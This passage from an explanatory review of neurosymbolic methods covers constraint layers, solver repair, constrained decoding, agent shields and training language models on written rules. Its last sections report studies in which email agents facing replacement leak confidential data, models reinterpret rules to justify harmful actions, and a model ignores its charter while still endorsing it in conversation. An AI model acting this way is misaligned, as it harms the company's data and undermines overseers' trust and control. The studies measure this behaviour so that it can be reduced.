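Here c is the 1 or 0, and Z is the total probability of the admissible combinations. For the traffic light with outputs of 0.8 and 0.6, Z is 0.52. "Red only" gets 0.32/0.52 = 62%, and all the probabilities match those of the three-output softmax.

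Semantic loss uses the same Z, but the two methods affect training differently. If the light is red, the loss with the layer is −ln(0.32/0.52) = 1.14 − 0.65 = 0.49, which is the ordinary label loss minus the semantic loss. Because the layer removes "both" from the possible outputs, the network no longer has to learn to avoid it, so the layer has to stay in place after training.

It also lets independent outputs represent the uncertainty caused by glare. If the network outputs 0.99 for each colour, almost all the probability falls on "both". After the layer removes that combination, red and green have 49.7% each and "neither" has 0.5%, which is close to the truth. For more complicated dependence between labels, q can be a mixture of independent distributions or a larger circuit. A program also compiles the rules into a circuit, and computing Z takes time at most proportional to the product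 of the two circuits' sizes.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on the grid paths and sushi rankings that Xu and colleagues had used for semantic loss, and on finding the cheapest route across 12-by-12 maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The table shows the percentage of answers that were entirely correct, with the percentage that obeyed the rule in brackets:

| Task | Labels only | With semantic loss | With the layer |
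|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 5.6 (7.0) | 28.5 (75.2) | 37.6 (100) |
| Sushi rankings | 1.0 (2.7) | 15.0 (69.8) | 20.8 (100) |
| Warcraft routes | 55.0 (56.9) | 59.4 (61.2) | 78.2 (100) |

The layer did best on every task, yet more than 60% of its grid paths were valid but incorrect. How much this matters depends on the task. The wrong Warcraft routes were nearly as efficient as the best ones, so a player could still use them, but a wrong ranking of someone's tastes has no similar use.

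Two methods with the same guarantee can also differ in accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues compared their probabilistic layer with the coherent network for hierarchies on 12 datasets whose labels form hierarchies. Neither method ever broke a rule, but the probabilistic layer got every label right more often on 11 of the datasets. On pictures of microscopic algae, for example, it did so 58.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the coherent network. On one dataset about gene functions, both did so only about 2% of the time.

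### Rules about quantities

Many rules concern numbers. In a synthetic patient record, for instance, the highest haemoglobin level must be at least as high as the lowest. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, tested five generators of synthetic tables on six datasets. On one dataset, more than 95% of the records from each generator broke at least one rule.

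Their remedy is a layer that sets one value at a time and keeps it within limits that follow from the rules. Suppose the rules are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5. Combining them to eliminate x₂ gives x₁ > 5. The layer uses this rule to set x₁, then sets x₂ above 5 and no higher than x₁. A generated pair (7, 3) becomes (7, 5.1), where 0.1 stands for any small margin, and (3, 3) becomes (5.1, 5.1). Without the combined rule, the layer could leave x₁ at 3, and then no value of x₂ would satisfy both rules.

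Stoian and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the rules, provided the rules don't contradict each other. Apart from the small margins, no other record that satisfies the rules is at least as close to the original in every value. Several records can meet this condition, and the order in which the layer sets the values determines which one it produces. If a model predicts a diabetes risk of 12% within five years and 9% within ten, the layer gives 12% for both if it sets the five-year risk first, and 9% for both if it sets the ten-year risk first. Users can have the layer start with the values that the model predicts most reliably.

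Later layers accept more kinds of rule. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes an extension that handles "or" between inequalities, such as "if these two values add up to more than 10, those two differ by less than 5". *CAffNet* (2026) proves a guarantee for linear inequalities that change with the input. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved limits by correcting the output in repeated small steps. Its guarantee is weaker because it requires certain regularity conditions and the output satisfies the rule only to within a chosen tolerance.

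### Repair by a solver

A solver can correct the output of a network that nobody is able to change. Giunchiglia and colleagues did this on ROAD-R by turning each prediction into a maximum satisfiability problem, or MaxSAT. Such a problem has two kinds of clause. A solution must satisfy all the hard clauses, while each soft clause has a weight that counts as a cost if the solution breaks it. For a traffic light that the network has labelled both red and green, the clauses are:

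- hard: ¬Red ∨ ¬Green, together with the other 242 rules
- soft: Red, Green, and one clause for each of the other 39 labels as predicted, such as ¬Car and ¬Bus

The solver returns the admissible prediction with the lowest total penalty. If every soft clause has a weight of 1, that is the prediction with the fewest changed labels. Dropping Red then carries the same penalty as dropping Green, although the network's output for Red was higher. Adding "pedestrian" to a box where the network's output for that label was 0.48 carries the same penalty as adding "bus" where the output was 0.01.

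Giunchiglia and colleagues therefore tried two other sets of weights. One uses each label's average precision, a measure of how reliably the network detects that label. The other multiplies average precision by the network's confidence in the particular prediction. With the second set, if the average precision is 0.7 for Red and 0.6 for Green, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for dropping Red and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for dropping Green, so the solver drops Green. If the average precision for Red were 0.4, its penalty would be 0.32, and the solver would drop Red despite the network's higher confidence in it.

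For arbitrary rules, deciding whether a prediction can be made admissible within a given number of changes is NP-complete. With 41 labels, though, each repair took about a millisecond at most.

Repair can also hide a mistake. If the light was green, changing {Red, Green} to {Red} produces a prediction that satisfies the rules but is wrong, and it removes the contradiction that might have alerted someone to the error. Keeping a record of repairs would preserve that warning.

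### Fifty-four models on ROAD-R

ROAD-R applied nine remedies to each of six video networks, giving 54 models. Three remedies added a penalty to the loss, based on product, Gödel or Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic. Three repaired the output, each using a different set of weights. The last three combined one of the penalties with the repair that used both reliability and confidence.

The team scored the models by frame mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a network finds the right boxes and labels them. These are the results for the network with the highest score before any remedy:

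| Remedy | Detection score | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.78 | at least 92% |
| Łukasiewicz penalty | 31.78 | no significant reduction |
| Repair with the fewest changes | 30.56 | none |
| Repair weighted by reliability and confidence | 30.78 | none |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and weighted repair | 31.81 | none |

The penalty raised the score by 1.00 points. The repair removed the violations and raised the score by another 0.03, but that difference means little because the scores are the best from several penalty weights and thresholds.

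None of the penalties significantly reduced violations in any of the six networks. The Łukasiewicz penalty raised the detection score of four networks, left one unchanged and lowered one. The Gödel penalty lowered the detection score of the network in the table to 29.57.

Repair with the fewest changes lowered every network's score by 0.16 to 0.40 points. Repair weighted by reliability never lowered a score, whether or not the weights also included confidence, and raised scores by at most 0.18 points. The pattern was the same when the team required a closer match between predicted and true boxes. Reliability-weighted repair can therefore guarantee admissible outputs on this dataset without losing accuracy, but engineers shouldn't expect repair alone to make a network noticeably better at detection.

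The program may also enforce the rules on boxes they were never meant to cover. If it repairs a box that the detector drew around empty road, it must add a false agent label to satisfy the rule that every box has an agent. The team gave each added label a score only 0.001 above the threshold, so that it ranks below more confident detections and does less damage to the overall score.

Other systems include the solver in training. NESTER, which Giunchiglia and colleagues describe in their survey, passes the network's outputs to a constraint program and trains the two together by backpropagation.

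### Designing proteins under constraints

A solver can also search for the best allowed answer from the start, using a network's learned scores. *A Generative Neuro‐Symbolic AI for Protein Sequence Design* (Defresne, Dessaux and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find a chain of amino acids that will fold into a given shape. For each pair of nearby positions in the shape, the network produces a 20-by-20 table with a score for every pairing of amino acid types. The solver then looks for the sequence with the best total score among those that satisfy the constraints.

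Most current protein design tools choose amino acids one at a time and cannot revise an early choice, which makes some constraints very hard to meet. One task was to design a protein with at most seven, six or five types of amino acid, fewer than in any known protein of its kind. Nobody knows in advance which types to use, so a step-by-step tool has no obvious way to start. The solver treats the limit as one more hard constraint, and the network needs no retraining. In software predictions, nearly all the designs with seven types folded into the intended shape. Results were less reliable with fewer types.

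In a laboratory test, the team designed pairs of proteins that should bind to each other but not to copies of themselves. Twelve of the solver's 14 designs bound as a pair, compared with 2 of 10 from ProteinMPNN, a leading step-by-step tool. ProteinMPNN also scored the solver's designs higher than its own, which suggests that its weakness was in the search, not in what it had learned.

The solver guarantees that a sequence meets a hard constraint, such as using at most five types of amino acid, but only an experiment can show whether the protein folds or binds. The solver treated the preference for mixed pairs as a goal to optimise, not a hard constraint. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so for large proteins the team used a faster method that may miss it.

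### Masking a language model's next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The rule for its output is often a grammar, which defines the valid strings, for example valid database queries. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the standard method. After each token, a parser lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid string. The program sets the probability of all others to 0, rescales the remaining probabilities and uses them to select the next token. Buleshnyi and colleagues' solver excluded invalid labels in the same way. Speed is no longer a serious obstacle, since *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports almost the same throughput as without a grammar.

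Masking ensures that every finished string is valid, but it can distort the model's probabilities. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 must be all zeros, while a string that starts with 1 can continue in any way. That allows 1 + 16 = 17 strings. If the model assigns all strings the same probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. But both 0 and 1 are permitted as the first digit, so masking leaves each with a probability of 1/2. After a first digit of 0, the only valid string is 00000, so it gets a probability of 1/2.

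Masking removes only the tokens that make a valid string impossible. It doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete a valid string after each remaining token. The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by that likelihood. In the example, the likelihood is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the odds of a 0 against a 1 change from 1:1 to 1:16. Computing this likelihood for a real language model is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

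The simplest solution is to let the model write freely and discard invalid strings. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that this gives the right probabilities but has no limit on the number of attempts. It would take about two attempts on average in the binary example, but could take millions with a strict grammar.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate the correction from the parser's current state. On their test grammars, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting probabilities and the correct ones was four to five times smaller than with masking alone, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) gives each partial output a weight that compensates for the distortion. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the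 language model with the mask in place and rewards it for good complete outputs.

*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) presents a method that works on whole sentences. The model first writes a sentence without restrictions. For each position, the program computes how likely other tokens would be if the rest of the sentence stayed the same. It treats the choices at different positions as independent, so a circuit of the kind used for semantic loss can draw similar sentences that obey the rule. The program then weights these sentences to correct for the approximation and picks one. The chosen sentence always obeys the rule, but its probability is only approximately right.

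On Sudoku, this method solved every test puzzle, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two general models from 2024, solved about 45% and 26%. The comparison shows little about the language model's ability, because any method that guarantees a valid grid will solve a puzzle with only one solution.

### From grammar to meaning

A grammar can check that a program has balanced brackets, but not that it does what the user asked. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends masking to rules about a program's meaning. Users supply a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that remove unacceptable programs from a set.

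ChopChop's introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. If the model has written "1+2", it can't add "+" next, because that would complete the even number 2 and no continuation could satisfy the rule. It can add another 2, because it could go on to write "1+221". To decide whether an addition is allowed, ChopChop builds a finite description of all the programs that begin with the resulting text, applies the pruners to it and checks whether any program remains. No algorithm can do this for every possible rule, so some pruners only approximate the rule.

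Nagy and colleagues tested three small code-writing models at five settings for randomness. In one task, the models had to rewrite a short program without changing its meaning. In the other, they had to write TypeScript code that compiles. The table adds up the successful runs for all models and settings:

| Task | Runs | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent programs | 150 | 26 | 39 | 124 |
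| TypeScript that compiles | 1,080 | 781 | 651 | 932 |

ChopChop did not reach 100% because some runs hit the 150-second time limit before finishing a program. The guarantee covers every program it returns, but it may not return one. A model's earlier code can also conflict with what it tries to write later. For example, one model declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. When a constraint blocks such a change, the model often fills the remaining space with comments or blank lines.

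The grammar alone was too permissive in the first task, where one model introduced its answer with an English sentence and the parser accepted the words as a series of function calls. In the second task it was too strict, because it covered only a small part of TypeScript and excluded code that would have compiled. An existing tool that covers more of the language succeeded in 1,035 runs, more than ChopChop. Compiling is also a modest goal, since a program that compiles can still produce wrong results.

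### Shielding an agent

For a system that acts, such as a robot or a self-driving car, the output to restrict is the next action. A shield is a program that checks each proposed action against a formal rule and blocks or replaces any action that breaks it. Marra and colleagues note that a shield can also work during training, when an agent tries out actions to see what happens and a mistake could injure someone.

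Like a parser, a shield has to look ahead. If a car needs 30 metres to stop and is 20 metres from a red light, it can no longer obey the rule. The shield must therefore reject actions that would lead to that position, so it needs a model of how the car and its surroundings behave. Marra and colleagues warn that the computation can grow substantially as the shield looks further ahead.

As with the emergency vehicle, the guarantee covers only what the network detects. If the network misses one red light in a thousand, the shield will let the car drive through that one. For such cases, Marra and colleagues suggest guaranteeing either a limit on the probability of a violation or compliance only under stated operating conditions.

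## When stating the rule improves the predictions

A system can obey a rule and still make inaccurate predictions. A program that labels every traffic light red never breaks ¬(Red ∧ Green), but it gets every green light wrong. Compliance and accuracy therefore need to be measured separately. On ROAD-R, repairing predictions with a solver removed every violation but barely changed the detection score. An explicit rule can improve accuracy only if it supplies something the network has not already learned from the labels.

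### The effect of a penalty on accuracy

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, worked out what a penalty for violations does to accuracy. They consider a classifier f that assigns each input to one class, and a rule that forbids some of the classes. The risk R(f) is the average probability that the classifier gives to wrong classes, and the violation V(f) is the average probability that it gives to forbidden ones. Training with a penalty looks for the model that minimises

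R(f) + ρ · V(f)

where ρ sets the weight of the penalty. Let f₀ be the available model with the lowest risk, f_∞ the one with the lowest violation, and f_ρ the one that minimises the sum. Then

R(f₀) ≤ R(f_ρ) ≤ R(f₀) + ρ · (V(f₀) − V(f_∞))

The first inequality holds because no model has a lower risk than f₀. With unlimited data, a penalty can therefore never improve on ordinary training. The second inequality limits how much the penalty can raise the risk. Since f_ρ minimizes R + ρV, R(f_ρ) + ρV(f_ρ) is at most R(f₀) + ρV(f₀). The violation V(f_ρ) is at least V(f_∞), and rearranging gives the bound.

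A penalty can do harm even when the rule is always right. Suppose training has to choose between two models with these average probabilities:

| Model | Correct class | Wrong but allowed | Forbidden | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With ρ = 1, the sums are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, so training picks B, the less accurate model. With ρ = 0.2, it picks A. They tie at ρ = 1/3, where the bound is 0.4 + 0.3/3 = 0.5, equal to B's risk. This bias disappears if the most accurate model also has the lowest violation. A large network that can closely match the true labels nearly meets this condition if the rule is correct.

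A penalty helps because real training sets are finite. A model may do well on the training examples by chance but worse on new ones, and this is more likely when there are more models to choose from. A penalty shrinks the set of models that training can select. Because risk lies between 0 and 1, the violation of f_ρ is at most V(f_∞) + 1/ρ. If some available model never breaks the rule and ρ = 10, training can select only models that give forbidden classes an average probability of 0.1 or less.

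Wang and colleagues measure the size of the set of models by its Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the models can fit random labels. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on the gap between training and test error. Estimating violations of the rule requires only unlabelled inputs, so the method works best when many are available.

The reduction in complexity can be small. For a linear classifier with c classes and m examples, the usual upper bound on complexity is √(c/m). If a rule excludes one class for every input, the improved bound is the average of √(c/m) and √((c − s)/m), where s depends on the data and is at most 1. The bound therefore falls by at most 9% with three classes and by less than 3% with ten. A rule that few models satisfy would lower it more.

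More data narrows the gap between training and test error with or without a penalty, but it does not remove the bias that the penalty introduces. A penalty that improves predictions with a hundred examples can therefore make them worse with a hundred thousand.

### Enforcing the rule at prediction time

Suppose a trained classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and a rule forbids the third. Strict enforcement sets the third probability to 0 and divides the others by 0.6. A softer version subtracts a number μ from the scores of forbidden classes before the softmax:

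| Enforcement | First class | Second class | Forbidden class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Soft (μ = 1) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Strict enforcement lowers the cross-entropy from 0.92 to 0.41 if the first class is correct, and from 1.61 to 1.10 if the second is. Either way, the reduction is 0.51, or −ln 0.6, which is the semantic loss of the original prediction. Wang and colleagues prove that the average reduction equals the average semantic loss for any rule that has no exceptions.

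But if the rule is wrong and the third class is correct, strict enforcement gives the correct answer a probability of 0, and the cross-entropy becomes infinite. Soft enforcement with μ = 1 improves the cross-entropy by 0.29 when the rule is right and worsens it by 0.71 when the rule is wrong. On inputs like this one, it therefore lowers the average cross-entropy if the rule is wrong less than 29% of the time. As μ approaches 0, this threshold rises toward 40%, the probability that the classifier originally gave to the forbidden class.

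The general theorem has the same form. Let V_ora be the share of inputs whose correct class is forbidden. Some strength of enforcement lowers the cross-entropy if and only if

V(f) > V_ora

Enforcing the rule can help exactly when the model breaks it more often than the true labels do. An engineer can estimate both rates from labelled test data, though mistakes in the labels will look like exceptions to the rule.

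Unlike cross-entropy, accuracy penalizes all mistakes equally, however confident the prediction. If a rule has no exceptions, every prediction that breaks the rule is already wrong, so replacing these predictions cannot reduce the number of completely correct answers. If the rule has exceptions, strict enforcement loses only the correct predictions that break the rule.

Enforcing the rule at prediction time does not shrink the set of models, so it does not narrow the gap between training and test error. A training penalty for breaking the rule does both, but it also leaves less for enforcement to correct. Suppose 5% of the true labels break the rule and at least one available model never breaks it. A penalty weight of 20 or more then keeps the selected model's violation at or below 5%, and enforcing the rule afterwards can no longer lower its cross-entropy.

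Engineers can also enforce the rule during training, as Ahmed and colleagues do with their probabilistic layer. Wang and colleagues prove that if the rule has no exceptions and data are unlimited, enforcing it during training gives a cross-entropy at least as low as adding strict enforcement after training. Their results cover tasks with one class per input, and they ran no experiments.

### A benchmark with adjustable rules

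NeSySy, the 2026 task generator by Buleshnyi and colleagues, lets researchers vary the rules and the data separately. For tasks with true-or-false outputs, it draws random three-part clauses, such as ¬A ∨ B ∨ C, and checks that some assignment satisfies all of them. A randomly initialised network, trained to produce varied outputs, then turns lists of ten numbers into 15 outputs. In the main tests, whenever a set of outputs broke the rules, a solver replaced it with the nearest set that obeyed them, so the data contained no exceptions to the rules.

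More clauses per output make the rules tighter. An ordinary network with independent outputs did worst at about two clauses per output. Looser rules exclude little. Tighter rules leave few possible answers, so among 3,000 examples there were only about 15 different answers at four clauses per output, compared with about 75 at two.

The team compared this plain network with three alternatives. One repaired its predictions with a solver. Another used CCN+, a correction layer that extends the coherent-by-construction network to all propositional rules. The third was a sequential model that never received the rules. The last three columns show the change in the percentage of completely correct answers:

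| Clauses per output | Violations, plain | Violations, sequential | Correction layer | Solver repair | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 1.1% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

Solver repair always improved the predictions, as it must on average when the rules have no exceptions. But changing the output layer helped about twice as much as supplying the rules. The sequential model still broke some of the rules, so Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest combining it with solver repair.

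The team then kept the rules at the hardest setting and varied the amount of training data:

| Training examples | Correction layer | Solver repair | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

Solver repair and the sequential model gained most at 400 examples and less as the data grew. The correction layer did worse than the plain network, although the gap at 16,000 examples is only about twice the standard error. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that the layer does badly because it corrects the outputs one at a time in a fixed order, while the solver considers them all together.

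The difference was larger for rules about numbers. A layer that moves each value in turn into its permitted range increased the average error by 38% at two clauses per output. Preparing this layer for tighter rules took so long that the program timed out. Solver repair reduced the error by 3% to 5% at every setting.

The benchmark may overstate the benefit of solver repair, because the same operation produced many of the labels. If the plain network learns roughly the generating network's outputs before repair, applying the solver again will often recover the label. The plain network's accuracy also depended heavily on how the data were made. It was 71% when the generator repaired outputs that broke the rules and 91% when it discarded them. The team used the same training settings throughout instead of tuning each method, so a carefully tuned correction layer might do better.

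### Small networks and few examples

Buleshnyi and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on tasks where the label shows only whether a set of hidden outputs satisfies a formula. They compared it with a network of the same design that predicted this yes-or-no answer directly. The two did about equally well when the formula was very loose or very strict, but DeepProbLog did better in between.

DeepProbLog's advantage also depended on the size of the network. With 30,000 examples and five hidden outputs, it was clearly ahead when both systems used a small network, but the plain network caught up as the team increased the depth from one layer to five. Making the underlying pattern in the data more complicated hurt the plain network but hardly affected DeepProbLog. An explicit formula can apparently replace some of the capacity a network would otherwise need. Marra and colleagues still call it a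 research hypothesis that encoded knowledge allows smaller models and less data, and these small synthetic tasks are not enough to settle it.

Larger claims about saving data need care, because the number of examples a network needs depends on its design as well as on whether it has the rules. *Position* (2026), which argues that reliable constraint reasoning requires symbolic components, compares two systems on Sudoku. NeurASP, which is given the rules, satisfied all of them after training on 25 examples, while a network that had to learn the rules used 216,000. *Position* attributes the saving to this difference in what the systems must learn. However, the 216,000 figure comes from one particular network from 2018. The network in *Less is More* learned to solve most very hard puzzles from 1,000 puzzles and their shuffled copies.

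### Evidence from hospitals, business records and images

Most of these experiments use artificial data, but *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tested how the value of real expert knowledge changes with the number of patients. The study used records of 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer to predict survival ten years after treatment. Five clinicians identified which features should always raise or always lower a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. Their answers produced nine rules, for example that a more advanced tumour never improves the chance of survival. The team built the rules into XGBoost, the tree-based method from the diabetes example.

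The rules made predictions more accurate when models were trained on data from 100 or 200 patients. From 300 patients onwards, models with and without the rules did equally well. The comparison covered 18 amounts of training data, from 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples for each.

The models still behaved differently, and the one without rules sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour, even after training on 68,345 patients. Both models ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time, so a test of accuracy alone would not reveal the fault. In a separate experiment, six clinicians compared charts showing which features had influenced each model's predictions. The more the two charts differed, the more often the clinicians preferred the model with rules.

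Results on business records show a greater danger. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, predicted how cases would end from records of sepsis care, loan applications and traffic fines. Their rules covered the order of events, waiting times and facts about each case. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for an LSTM without rules, the same type of network with all the rules added at once, and a version with weaker, filtered rules:

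| Records | No rules | All rules at once | Weighted and filtered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis care | 70.6 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
| Loans, 2012 | 52.4 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
| Loans, 2017 | 69.5 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
| Traffic fines | 66.9 | 46.4 | 68.2 |

With all the rules at once, only 21% of the yes-or-no predictions for sepsis were correct. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to networks satisfying rules by making the rules' premises false. As a remedy, they first train the network with a weight of 0.8 on the labels and 0.2 on the rules, then measure each rule's truth on held-out cases and drop the rules whose truth is low or varies widely.

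Filtering rules this way suits hints that may be unreliable. It is risky for legal or safety requirements, because the program might drop a requirement that people often broke in the past.

The largest gain, from an F1 of 73.3% to 90.0%, came on a sepsis test in which 32% of the cases obeyed the rules, compared with only 4% of the training cases. But the researchers had added test cases that satisfied both the rules and the outcome, which favours a model trained on those rules. A related study, *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026), also found that Logic Tensor Networks with domain rules beat models trained on data alone, though the gain was only about 2% on the large set of traffic fines.

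Image tasks give similarly uneven results. On driving videos, *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) reports better detection from fuzzy-logic penalties without extra labels, although training took about 2.75 times as long. *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (Protopapadakis, Makantasis and Giannoutakis, 2026) classifies land cover in images with many colour bands. Its rule requires each example to lie closer to a typical member of its own class than to those of other classes. Adding the rule raised the F1 score by 8.8, 5.5 and 1.6 points on three scenes and lowered it by 0.6 on the fourth. The gains were larger on scenes with fewer labelled pixels, but four scenes that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for a trend. The rule also concerns how the network arranges its classes and adds no facts about land cover.

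### Wrong and missing rules

In the prostate study, Vallon and colleagues also tried constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge, and these made the predictions worse. The clinicians' own rules did not make them worse at any size of training set. So although the two models were equally accurate with more data, this does not mean that arbitrary rules would be harmless. NeSySy cannot show the harm from a wrong rule, because its data always satisfy the rules.

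A missing rule usually does less damage than a false one. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) tested both on the addition of handwritten digits. Deleting soft rules at random made digit recognition gradually worse. The method failed mainly when a false rule that supported a reasoning shortcut was added, and the harm grew with the rule's weight.

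Removing a useful rule can worsen a model's intermediate predictions without noticeably affecting its final answers. In the same study, removing rules about the order of the digits lowered the F1 score for recognising them from 0.50 to 0.26. Removing rules about odd and even digits as well lowered it to 0.21. The score for the sums stayed at about 0.99 throughout.

A faulty logic program can train a network to make mistakes. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from a task about family relationships, where the program could not derive the right answer from the true facts in a story. A network trained through Scallop reached that answer by outputting the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Because training rewards correct final answers, the network learns to compensate for the program's errors by misreading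 its input.

An inaccurate rule can still improve predictions. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) trained a network only on samples up to 15 days old and tested it on older ones. The true effect of age followed a logarithmic curve, but the constraint imposed a square-root curve. Imposing it over the full range of ages reduced the error on older samples, because networks without the constraint were even further from the true curve. Imposing it only within the range of the training data did not help with older samples.

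Exceptions to a rule are hardest to find when labels are scarce, which is also when the rule could help most. If none of 100 randomly chosen labelled examples breaks a rule, its true exception rate could still be as high as 3%. A rule that holds for most people may also fail for a small group that the sample misses. Soft enforcement is safer in such cases, unless the system must obey the rule whatever the data show.

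Writing good rules also takes time. Vallon and colleagues say they studied only one disease partly because collecting reliable knowledge required long collaboration between engineers and doctors. They suggest building shared libraries of accepted medical rules. De Santis and colleagues extracted some of their rules automatically from event records, which takes less work. But a rule mined from the training data adds no outside knowledge, and may only repeat a pattern the network could have learned without it.

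## Language models, written rules and symbolic tools

Every method described so far needs someone to write the rule as a formula, a penalty or a program. A language model can take the rule as an ordinary sentence, and its training text probably contained many similar sentences. The criticism that networks learn only from labels therefore does not apply well to language models, but there is still no guarantee that their output will follow the rule.

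### A rule as training text and as input

A language model trains by predicting the next token of a text. The loss is again cross-entropy, and the label is whichever token comes next. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "A traffic light must never show red and green together". After "red and", the label is "green", and the loss is

L = −ln P(green | A traffic light must never show red and)

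Gradient descent raises this probability, so the rule enters training as data. A video network trained on ROAD-R, by contrast, gets only boxes and their labels. But the sentence trains the model to complete a statement of the rule. Obeying the rule in a real task requires different outputs, so a model may learn to do one without the other.

A user can also put the rule in the prompt. The model then computes P(y | x, r), the probability of output y given the task x and the text of the rule r. A model that has learned to follow instructions can apply a rule that appeared nowhere in its training data, without any change to its weights.

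Like the sequential models for multi-label tasks, a language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. It can therefore avoid "both red and green" while remaining unsure which lamp is lit. But its softmax gives every token some probability, so a violation remains possible unless a program masks the forbidden tokens. Small risks add up over a long task. If each of 40 actions had an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, about a third of all runs would contain a violation.

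### Training on the text of the rules

Developers want chatbots to refuse some requests and answer others, and for years they taught this mainly through examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objected that the usual methods used written safety rules only to produce training labels. The model never received the rules and had to infer them from the examples, which took a lot of data and left the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests unclear. This is the neurosymbolic complaint about labels, but OpenAI's remedy involved no formal logic:

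1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the model's prompt, collect its reasoning and its answers, and then delete the rules from the prompts.
3. Train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them when they are absent.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that has the rules scores the answers.

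OpenAI reported that o1, which was trained this way, resisted trick requests better than GPT-4o and other models of the time and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the written rules.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained a model on synthetic documents that discuss a written specification of its intended behaviour, and then on examples of that behaviour. In a small demonstration, they trained two copies of a model on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, while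 the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Both explanations fitted the examples, just as both the counting rule and the nesting rule fitted the strings of parentheses, and each copy learned the explanation given in its documents.

The main experiment placed models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced. The agent then has a chance to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. The table shows how often two models took a harmful action:

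| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the rules, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The middle row imitates deliberative alignment but leaves out its reinforcement learning stage, so the full method may perform better than this row shows. The documents helped less as the number of examples grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents, though with them it needed about a tenth as many of these examples to do equally well. Formal rules also help most when examples are scarce.

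The wording of the rules also mattered. Models that had learned a bare list of five rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time. The rate fell to 12% when Li and colleagues split the rules into more detailed ones, and to 2% when they explained the reasons for each rule.

### When examples outweigh the text

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. A written charter sets the rules; for instance, a crew's skill rating must be at least as high as the voyage's difficulty. A dispatcher could instead ignore the charter and pick the cheapest crew.

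Researchers trained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for how a dispatcher should choose crews. They then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. This time the model followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts, though in conversation it still recited the charter and endorsed it about as much as before.

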